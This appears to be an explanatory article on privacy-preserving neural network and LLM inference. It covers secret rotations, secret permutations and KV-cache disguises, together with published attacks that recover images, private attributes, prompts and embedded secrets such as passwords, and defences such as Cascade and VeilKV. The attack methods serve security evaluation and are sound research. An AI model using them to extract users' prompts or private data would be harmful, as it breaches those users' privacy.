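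Zhang and colleagues state that homomorphic encryption takes roughly 809 to 3,236 times as much computation as their method. These ratios compare the 3.56 seconds per image taken by Gazelle, an encrypted system from 2018, with 0.0044 seconds for their five-dimensional network and 0.0011 seconds for their three-dimensional one. Gazelle was running a small three-layer network and theirs was much deeper, so the gap could be larger for identical networks. The ratios also use only one encrypted system. More importantly, the two methods don't offer the same protection, so the ratios don't show how much more computation encryption needs for equal security.

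### Six attackers

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the network's weights and sees the rotated features, but does not know the rotation. They tested six attackers that Xiang and colleagues had designed.

Two of the attackers try to reconstruct the image. The first guesses 1,000 random rotations, undoes each one and uses a trained network called a discriminator to choose the result that looks most like a real feature. Another network then turns that feature into an image. The second attacker trains a network to reconstruct images directly from rotated features, without looking for the rotation.

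People then judged whether they could identify the original from the reconstruction. The table gives the share they could identify, using whichever attacker did better:

| Network and images | Ordinary | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 84% | 18% | 10% | 8% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 94% | 28% | 10% | – |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 96% | 20% | 6% | – |
| VGG-16, 200 bird species | 94% | 16% | 26% | – |
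| AlexNet, faces | 96% | 4% | 16% | 6% |

Rotating the features makes these attacks much less effective, and it worked much better than adding random noise to ordinary features. With the strongest noise, people could still identify 76% of the LeNet reconstructions, and the classification error rose to 34.4%. But the protection from rotation is incomplete, because people could identify about a quarter of the birds from the three-dimensional network. Both birds and faces were easier to identify from that network than from the two-dimensional one.

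The other four attackers try to infer a private attribute. Three use classifiers trained on reconstructed images or on features after undoing a guessed rotation. The fourth looks for the most similar known examples. In one test, the user's network sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, and the attackers tried to find which of the 100 narrower classes each image belonged to. The best attacker was right 61.5% of the time with the ordinary network, 12.8% with d = 2, 5.8% with d = 3 and 2.1% with d = 5, compared with 1% for random guessing.

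In another test, the attackers tried to infer ten attributes from photographs of faces. The best attacker's error rate rose from 13.2% with the ordinary network to 25.4% with d = 5. This increase is harder to interpret because the published results do not include the baseline error rate from always giving the more common answer. If an attribute such as baldness is rare, always answering "no" gives a low error rate without any access to the features.

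Zhang and colleagues also measured the angle between the guessed direction of the real values and the true one. A random guess is off by 90 degrees on average in any number of dimensions, because every direction has an opposite. In the plane, the attackers were off by 45 to 49 degrees in ten of eleven tests, so by this measure they had learned something about the key. In three dimensions they were off by 76 to 85 degrees. In five they were off by 88 to 91, which is no better than chance.

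### What any rotation leaves visible

The rest of this argument is a derivation from the design, not the result of an experiment. Let x and y be two points before the rotation R, each made up of a real value and its decoys. A rotation preserves inner products, so

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y.

Setting y = x shows that the rotation also preserves lengths. In the worked example, the squared lengths are 10 and 29 and the inner product is 11, both before and after the rotation. The server can compute these numbers for every feature and every pair of features. For example, it can calculate that the first real value lies between −3.16 and 3.16, since no coordinate can exceed the length √10 in absolute value.

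The lengths and inner products also determine the arrangement of the points, except for a rotation or reflection of all the points together. In the first section's terms, the server can compute the features' orbit but not their place in it. If an image has 1,000 features in the plane, a single secret angle hides all 2,000 of their numbers, including the decoys.

To read the real values, the server needs only the direction in which they now point. Zhang and colleagues report that reconstructions usually show the same object if their directions are less than 5 degrees apart. By that rule, their own formulas imply 36 distinguishable directions in the plane, about 530 in three dimensions and about 92,000 in five. A standard encryption key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, a 39-digit number. If each guess took as long as a full run of the five-dimensional network, testing 92,000 would take less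 than seven minutes. (Covering every direction would take somewhat more guesses, because the regions around them overlap.)

In five dimensions, the experiment's 1,000 random guesses had only about a 1% chance of including one within 5 degrees of the true direction. Still, the closest guess would typically have been about 15 degrees away, and the discriminator failed to identify it.

A server that knows part of the image may not need to guess. Suppose every photograph has the same logo in a corner. The attacker knows the encoder's weights, so it can compute the real features there, provided that the encoder's filters cover only a small part of the image. Let u be the secret direction, written as a list of d numbers with total length 1. The inner product of u with a rotated point is the point's real value. If the server knows that the real values in the example are 3 and 2, it can write

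u₁ + 3u₂ = 3 and −2.8u₁ + 4.6u₂ = 2.

The solution is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the server can use it to recover every other real value in the image. In d dimensions, d known values are enough if their equations are independent. The server does not need to know the decoys. None of the six attackers tried to solve for the key this way. Homomorphic encryption adds random errors to prevent this kind of attack.

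### What the decoys are meant to add

If the server knows nothing about the image, it has to recognise the right direction from the features themselves. Ordinary features could make this easy, because an encoder that ended with a standard ReLU would produce many zeros. A real value of 3 with a decoy of 0 would become (1.8, 2.4), and a real value of 0 with a decoy of 5 would become (−4, 3). Other pairs containing a zero would fall on the same two perpendicular lines, so the server would only have to decide which line held the real values.

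Removing the zeros might not be enough. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can separate two unrelated signals that a rotation has mixed, unless both follow a bell curve. It needs no examples of the original signals.

Zhang and colleagues try to remove such clues by training the encoder against a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish a real feature from the result of undoing a wrong rotation. The encoder learns to make the two look alike while keeping enough information for the task. If this worked perfectly, every direction would look equally plausible to the attacker.

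But a discriminator's failure shows only that this network found no usable difference after this much training. Another network or a statistical test might find one. The first image attacker also uses a discriminator to pick its rotation, and the encoder was trained to fool discriminators. Similarly, graph networks withstood an older gradient attack but not GRAIN, which was designed for them. A proof would have to cover every possible attacker.

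### A theorem about a secret rotation

A proof is possible for a related method. *Secure Data Sharing With Flow Model* (Wu, Du and Yuan, 2020) considers a company that wants a contractor to train a model on its images without being able to recover them. The method uses a flow model, a reversible network that turns images into features that approximately follow a bell curve. The company rotates or reflects each image's whole list of features by multiplying it by the same secret matrix, then runs the network backwards to get a disguised image. The contractor trains on the disguised images, so the method needs no equivariant layers.

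The theorem holds even if an attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the original images completely. Suppose the features follow independent standard bell curves exactly. This distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating the features doesn't change it, and the disguised images contain no information about the matrix. If a guess counts as successful when it is among the 1% of possible matrices closest to the true one, no attacker can succeed more than 1% of the time.

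Real features only approximate this distribution. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and the ideal distributions give to any event, n the number of images and q the share of matrices that count as successful guesses. The chance of success is then at most

q + nD.

If n = 50,000, q = 0.01 and D = 0.00001, the bound is 51%. If D is 0.00002 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A designer would therefore have to check that the proof's condition holds, and for large datasets that condition is very strict.

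The theorem also protects only the matrix. The same matrix acts on every image, so the contractor can still compute the inner product between any two images' features and recognise which images are nearly identical. The theorem does not cover an attacker who has some originals and their disguised versions. For colour images 32 pixels wide, each feature list has 3,072 entries, and 3,072 independent pairs would be enough to solve for the matrix.

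Zhang and colleagues have no comparable theorem for their trained decoys. Published attacks by outsiders on the complex-valued network or its extensions are also hard to find. Sheverdin, Knijff and colleagues re-examined the original claims about the two-dimensional version in *Reproducibility report of "Interpretable Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Privacy Protection"* (2021). Such a replication can show whether the original results can be reproduced, but the attacks derived here from inner products, known image regions and independent component analysis would be a harder test.

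## Do secret permutations protect the prompts sent to a language model?

A secret permutation does not reliably hide a prompt. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups designed systems in which a server runs a language model on shuffled numbers. They argued that the shuffle was safe because nobody could try every possible order, but later attacks recovered the prompts without doing so.

Shuffling, like secret rotation, is appealing because it is much faster than cryptography. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CENTAUR*, give the example of BERT-base, a small language model that took 881 seconds to process an input with one cryptographic method. The computers involved spent 865 of those seconds exchanging 66 GB of data. Shuffling takes almost no time because a computer only moves numbers around.

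### Running a transformer on shuffled numbers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called features, so a prompt becomes a table with a row for each token and a column for each feature. Shuffling the rows reorders the tokens, while shuffling the columns reorders the features within every token's list.

Self-attention without position encodings or a mask is equivariant to reordering the rows, as the first section explained. In *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) add the position encodings before shuffling the rows, so the model still has them. The user's device sends the rows in a secret order, the server processes them, and the device restores the order of the results.

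This is less useful for models that write text from left to right, because the server also needs the causal mask in the same shuffled order. Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (STIP), point out that the server could work out the order from the mask. The mask shows how many tokens each token may draw on, which reveals its position. Short prompts also have few possible orders, with only 120 for five tokens.

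Shuffling the columns avoids both problems, but the weights must be shuffled to match. Suppose a token has the features 5, 2 and 7, and a layer multiplies them by the weights 1, 3 and 0. The total is 5 + 6 + 0 = 11. If the features arrive as 7, 5 and 2 and the server holds the weights as 0, 1 and 3, the total is 0 + 5 + 6 = 11. The server can compute the right total without being given the original order. Functions that act on each number separately again need no change, and neither do the normalisation steps, which depend only on the average and spread of the list.

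Xu and colleagues prove this for whole transformers. Let Z be the table of features, P a permutation of its columns and T the network. Then

T_P(ZP) = T(Z)P,

where T_P is the same network with each square weight matrix W replaced by P⁻¹WP and its other weights reordered to match. This differs from the equivariance in earlier sections, because the network changes along with the input. The proof also covers training. A server that trains on shuffled data ends up with a shuffled copy of the weights it would otherwise have learned. Convolutions are an exception, because their sliding filters depend on which numbers are neighbours.

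### Who holds the key

Xu and colleagues claim only that shuffling disguises the data and the model to some extent, and they say it protects less than homomorphic encryption. Three other designs go further.

STIP involves a developer, a cloud company and a user, because companies that develop models often rent another company's computers to run them. The developer shuffles the model's weights, using separate permutations for different layers, and sends the shuffled weights to the cloud company. The developer gives users only the permutations for the model's input and output. A user's device turns the prompt into features, shuffles them, sends them to the cloud and unshuffles the scores that come back. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, STIP generated 100 tokens in about 3 seconds. They report that CipherGPT, a cryptographic system, takes over 25 minutes to generate one token with the small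 model GPT-2.

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines shuffling with secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking parts and gives one to each party. For example, if arithmetic wraps round at 100, 7 can become 62 and 45. Neither part reveals anything alone, and the parties can add and multiply shared numbers fairly quickly. Other functions, such as those that language models use in place of ReLU, are much slower to compute this way. PermLLM therefore lets the user compute them on the unsplit numbers, shuffled into an order that only the model provider and a helper know. With a model of 6 billion weights, it generated a token about every 3 seconds on a fast connection.

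Centaur, a system by Luo and colleagues, also combines the two methods, but it lets the cloud company see the shuffled numbers. It was 5 to 30 times faster than the cryptographic systems they compared it with.

| Scheme | What it shuffles | Who knows the permutations | Who sees the shuffled numbers | Argument for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens, features or both | Data owner | Cloud server | A disguise, weaker than encryption |
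| STIP | Features and weights | Developer; users know two of them | Cloud server | Number of permutations; low statistical correlation |
| PermLLM | Intermediate values, within rows and between them | Model provider and a helper | User | Number of permutations |
| Centaur | Weights and intermediate values | Developer; the user knows one of them | Cloud server | Number of permutations; low statistical correlation; failed attacks |

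Luo and colleagues found a leak in STIP that an attacker can exploit without guessing the permutations. To score how relevant one token is to another, a transformer multiplies two lists of features position by position and adds up the products. Shuffling both lists the same way only reorders the products, so the total doesn't change. STIP therefore exposes the true table of relevance scores to the server. Luo and colleagues ran a published attack on such tables and measured how much of the original text it recovered in the right order. It scored 100% for BERT-large and 96.7% for GPT-2-large.

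Centaur shuffles these tables too. Luo and colleagues ran three published attacks on its shuffled values for BERT-large. The average scores were 3.9%, 2.6% and 0.4%, about the same as for random numbers, compared with 84%, 59% and 38% without the shuffle. But these attacks target ordinary intermediate values, so an attack designed for shuffled values would be a better test. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling cannot directly provide theoretical security.

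### Why the number of permutations proves little

LLaMA2-7b represents each token with 4,096 features, which can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with 13,020 digits. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a server has a negligible chance of guessing the right permutation. This is correct, but an attacker doesn't need to guess if they can find the permutation or the text another way.

Yuan and colleagues themselves describe two ways to learn the secret permutations. A server that knows the features of one prompt both before and after the shuffle can recover the permutation by matching columns. A cloud company could also sign up as a user, receive the permutations and read the prompts of every user who has the same ones. Yuan and colleagues recommend changing the permutations from time to time and running several differently shuffled copies of the model, at the extreme one for each user.

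A more basic problem is that a shuffle leaves the set of values unchanged. Suppose a model's vocabulary has three words, each with three features:

| Word | Features | Features in ascending order |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4, 1, 7 | 1, 4, 7 |
| dog | 2, 9, 3 | 2, 3, 9 |
| bird | 5, 8, 5 | 5, 5, 8 |

If the server sees 7, 4 and 1, it can sort the numbers and match them to the word "cat". Longer lists have far more permutations, but they tend to make this matching easier because two words are less likely to have nearly the same values. Luo and colleagues argue that permutations suit large models because the protection grows with the length of the list. This is true if the server has to guess the order, but not if it can compare the contents.

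Zheng and colleagues recognised that a permutation leaves the set of values unchanged. They noted that an attacker with exponential computing power could in theory try every possible input until one produced the same set. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens, so this search looks infeasible.

STIP and Centaur also rely on distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the correlation between original and shuffled features fell from 0.14 for lists of 128 numbers to 0.017 for lists of 8,192. They also cite a theorem that shuffled features correlate with the originals, on average, no more strongly than a single number computed from each token's features would.

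A single number can be enough to identify a token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits of information, and a standard 32-bit number can hold that much. A low correlation between the shuffled values and the originals doesn't prevent an attacker from guessing a token, computing its features and checking whether the values match.

### Searching one token at a time

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who knows the model can recover a prompt one token at a time. In a model with a causal mask, a token's features do not depend on later tokens, so the attacker can identify the first token, then the second, and so on. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 5 million comparisons, while trying every possible prompt would take up to 10²⁵⁰.

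The attacker has to accept near matches because of rounding errors, so the search succeeds only if different tokens rarely produce almost the same features. If two tokens fitted equally well at each of the 50 positions, about 10¹⁵ candidate prompts would remain.

Near matches were enough to recover the text. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), another version of the same work, Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, using features from six layers of the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without any shuffle, the attack recovered every text perfectly from every Gemma layer tested, and at least 99.7% of the texts from every Llama layer tested. It typically took about 2 minutes per text because it used a language model to predict likely next tokens and had to check only about 100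 at each position. Small tests on texts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

These percentages apply to unshuffled features. Thomas and colleagues also adapted the attack to cases where the tokens, the features or both are shuffled, and describe the results as nearly perfect. For shuffled features, the attack compares sorted values, as in the example of the three words. They also report that the attack remains effective against various defences that add noise.

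Unsurprisingly, unprotected features reveal the text. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports recovering more than 90% of the words in most settings when several computers share the work of running a model. Thomas and colleagues found that shuffling the features hardly changes this.

The attack needs a causal mask and, in its basic form, the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but STIP and Centaur are meant for models whose weights are private. Thomas and colleagues state that their attack does not need the weights against either scheme. They conclude that STIP, Centaur and PermLLM are insecure.

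This conclusion needs a qualification for PermLLM, where the party who sees the shuffled numbers is the user, who already knows the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason a search through possible inputs would not matter. With the roles they describe, an attacker gains nothing by recovering the prompt. The shuffle also has to protect the provider's model from the user, and attacks that recover prompts don't test that protection.

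### Sixteen states instead of 21 trillion

Some newer designs combine a shuffle with other secret transformations, which makes it harder to compare sets of values. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied one such design, KV-Cloak, which protects stored data.

When a language model processes a prompt, it keeps two lists of numbers for every token, called the key and the value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. This store is the KV cache. Services often move caches to other machines or reuse them between requests, and anyone who can read a cache may be able to recover the prompt. KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks, which in most of the tests held 16 tokens each. It replaces the table of values V for each block by

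C = SP(VM + A).

Here M rotates the features, A adds a marker to one row so that the service can later undo the shuffle, P shuffles the rows, and S mixes the rows together. KV-Cloak uses a new P for each block but the same S, M and A.

KV-Cloak counts the possible shuffles, as PermLLM does. A block of 16 rows has 16! permutations, about 2.1 × 10¹³. But permutations protect a block only if they produce different results, and the attacker can choose a prompt for which most of them don't.

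Suppose a block has three rows and the prompt repeats a single word, so that every row is 2 5. The marker adds 1 to both numbers in one row. There are six ways to shuffle the rows, but only three possible results:

```
3 6     2 5     2 5
2 5     3 6     2 5
2 5     2 5     3 6
```

Each result comes from two different permutations, because swapping the two unmarked rows changes nothing. This is the rule from the first section that the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser equals the size of the group. For a block of 16 identical rows, 15! permutations leave the marked row where it is, so the number of results is

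16! / 15! = 16.

The rotation M and the mixing S don't change the number of possible results, because they are the same each time. The number does depend on the marker, because two rows with the same marker would give 120 results, and 16 rows with different markers would give 16! again. The attack of Yi and colleagues targets a marker in a single row, though more results would not by themselves make the design secure.

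The small number of states matters because they share the same secrets. Any two differ only in the position of the marker, so subtracting one from the other removes the repeated word and leaves an expression that contains only secrets. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from a few exceptional cases, the 16 states and the known word determine M, the marker and the columns of S, but not the order of those columns. Their proof depends on KV-Cloak rotating the features in separate pairs, because one known word would not be enough to determine an arbitrary rotation of the whole list.

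Each protected block shows one of the 16 states at random, so seeing all of them takes about 54 blocks on average. In 100 trials with different secrets, 512 tokens of repeated text were never enough, 1,024 were enough in 60 trials, and 2,048 were enough in all 100.

### What the attack recovered

Yi and colleagues tested their attack on 3,000 real user prompts, using eleven models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They tested one model with two extra block sizes, for a total of thirteen configurations. (Their abstract mentions nine models and eleven configurations, but their full results list eleven and thirteen.) After working out the secrets for a configuration, they recovered every token in every complete block of the test prompts. The attack also succeeded on caches from a running server.

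It recovers which tokens a block contains and how often each occurs, but not their order. Yi and colleagues used a language model to guess the order for 602 of the prompts:

| Ordering method | Tokens in the right position | Prompts entirely correct | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, with earlier blocks as context | 28.6% | 1 of 602 | 0.947 |
| Language model, each block alone | 11.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.927 |
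| Random order within each block | 7.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.817 |

The similarity score comes from a program that compares the meaning of two texts, with 1 being a perfect match. Random order scores 0.817, so most of the similarity comes from having the right words close to their original places. Exact sentences remain hard to reconstruct, but a reader could often tell what a prompt was about.

Some secrets don't depend on word order. In another test, Yi and colleagues put an invented password, card number or similar private detail into each of 100 requests. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 candidates. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker identified the right candidate 97.5% of the time on average, with ties decided at random, compared with 1% by guessing. An attacker could use this method to confirm a suspicion or narrow down a list, but the test doesn't show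 that an attacker could extract a password without candidates.

The attack has demanding requirements. The attacker must know the public model and be able to read protected caches, as the operator of a storage service might. The attacker must also submit prompts that the service protects with the same secrets as the victim's. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services reuse secrets. The attack uses only the values from the model's first layer, because each of those depends on a single token.

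Yi and colleagues call the weakness a problem for the whole family of designs. They found the same collapse in two others, PermLLM and a shuffle of token order that Thomas and colleagues had implemented. PermLLM also shuffles the numbers within each row, so the collapse appears only after each row of its output is sorted. The counting argument therefore fails for these two designs as well, but Yi and colleagues did not recover any secrets or prompts from them, and they acknowledge that each would need its own method.

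Yi and colleagues contacted the developers of KV-Cloak, who set up a private channel and invited a detailed report. Yi's team submitted it on November 3, 2026, and the developers confirmed the vulnerability on November 17.

### Changing the secrets more often

The simplest defence is to stop reusing secrets. When Yi and colleagues replaced S, M and the marker, an attack using the previously recovered secrets recovered only 0.4% of the tokens. When they replaced S and the marker but kept M, it recovered 1.7%. However, recovery returned to 100% when the attacker repeated the calibration with the new secrets. Changing secrets frequently therefore limits how many prompts one calibration exposes. To block the attack entirely, a service must never use the same secrets for an attacker's prompt and another user's prompt.

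Even a separate secret for each request would leave some information visible. Yi and colleagues tested a version of the defence that rotates the rows and columns and rescales the rows. Without recovering any secrets, they compared protected blocks with 100 candidate texts, using quantities that rotations leave unchanged. The correct text was the best match for 258 of 602 prompts with a Qwen model and 402 of 602 with a Llama model, compared with about 6 expected by chance for each model.

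Using a new shuffle for every prompt would not prevent the token-by-token search of Thomas and colleagues either, because the search compares the contents of a shuffled list with what each candidate token would produce.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) proposes another disguise. It cites the attack of Thomas and colleagues and an attack on disguised token features. This disguise was not among the three designs that Yi and colleagues tested for the collapse. Assessing any scheme of this kind requires knowing which quantities stay the same under the disguise and how many users share a secret.

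### Splitting the prompt or adding dummies

Thomas and colleagues responded to their own attack with Cascade, which divides the tokens of a prompt among several parties. No party receives the features of every token, so none can search through the prompt from beginning to end. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade resisted both their attack and earlier ones, and that it remains efficient. Cascade assumes that the parties don't cooperate, because together they would have the features that the attack needs.

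Another approach keeps the shuffle but mixes dummy inputs with the real ones, which can provide differential privacy. Suppose the server sees only how often each token occurs, and the user adds a random number of copies of the word "diabetes", from 0 to 99. The server then sees between 0 and 99 copies if the word is not in the prompt, and between 1 and 100 if it occurs once. Each total from 1 to 99 is equally likely in both cases. Only a total of 0 or 100 reveals whether the word was in the prompt, and the chance of this is 1% in either case. In the notation of the section on training data, this gives ε = 0 and δ = 0.01 for one occurrence of one word.

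Unlike the counting argument, this guarantee holds against every attack that uses only the totals. But protecting each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 this way would add about 5 million dummies to a prompt, though a larger ε would reduce that number. The guarantee also doesn't cover the later layers of a language model, where a token's features depend on its neighbours. A server that has access to those features might recognise the dummies because they don't fit into a plausible sentence. The model also has to ignore the dummies when it answers, without revealing to the server which ones they are.

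### Encrypting the stored cache

Ordinary encryption is an alternative for caches in storage, because nobody needs to compute on them until the model uses them again. Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV, which encrypts each block with a standard cipher and adds a code that reveals any tampering. VeilKV ties each private block to one user, one request and one key period. Requests that begin with the same public text can still share the blocks for that text.

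A repeated word gives the attacker no comparable advantage here. The cipher's security doesn't depend on how varied the prompt is, and knowing the text of one block doesn't reveal the key. In tests, VeilKV restored every cache exactly and rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter a block or use it for the wrong request. The designers ran these tests themselves, so the results check the implementation but don't replace an outside attack.

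Encryption takes longer than KV-Cloak, mainly because the data has to move from the graphics processor to the main processor and back. On Llama-3.1-8B, encrypting a cache typically took 103 to 555 milliseconds, depending on the length of the prompt, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. Decrypting it took 37 to 494 milliseconds, compared with about 51 for KV-Cloak to restore it.

VeilKV also solves a narrower problem than STIP or Centaur. It can protect a prompt from the operator of a storage service, but not from a company that runs the model on its own unprotected machines. A trusted part of the system has to decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so the computer that runs the model still has the real values. The prototype only simulates the secure hardware that would hold the keys, and it assumes that nobody can restore an older copy of its records.
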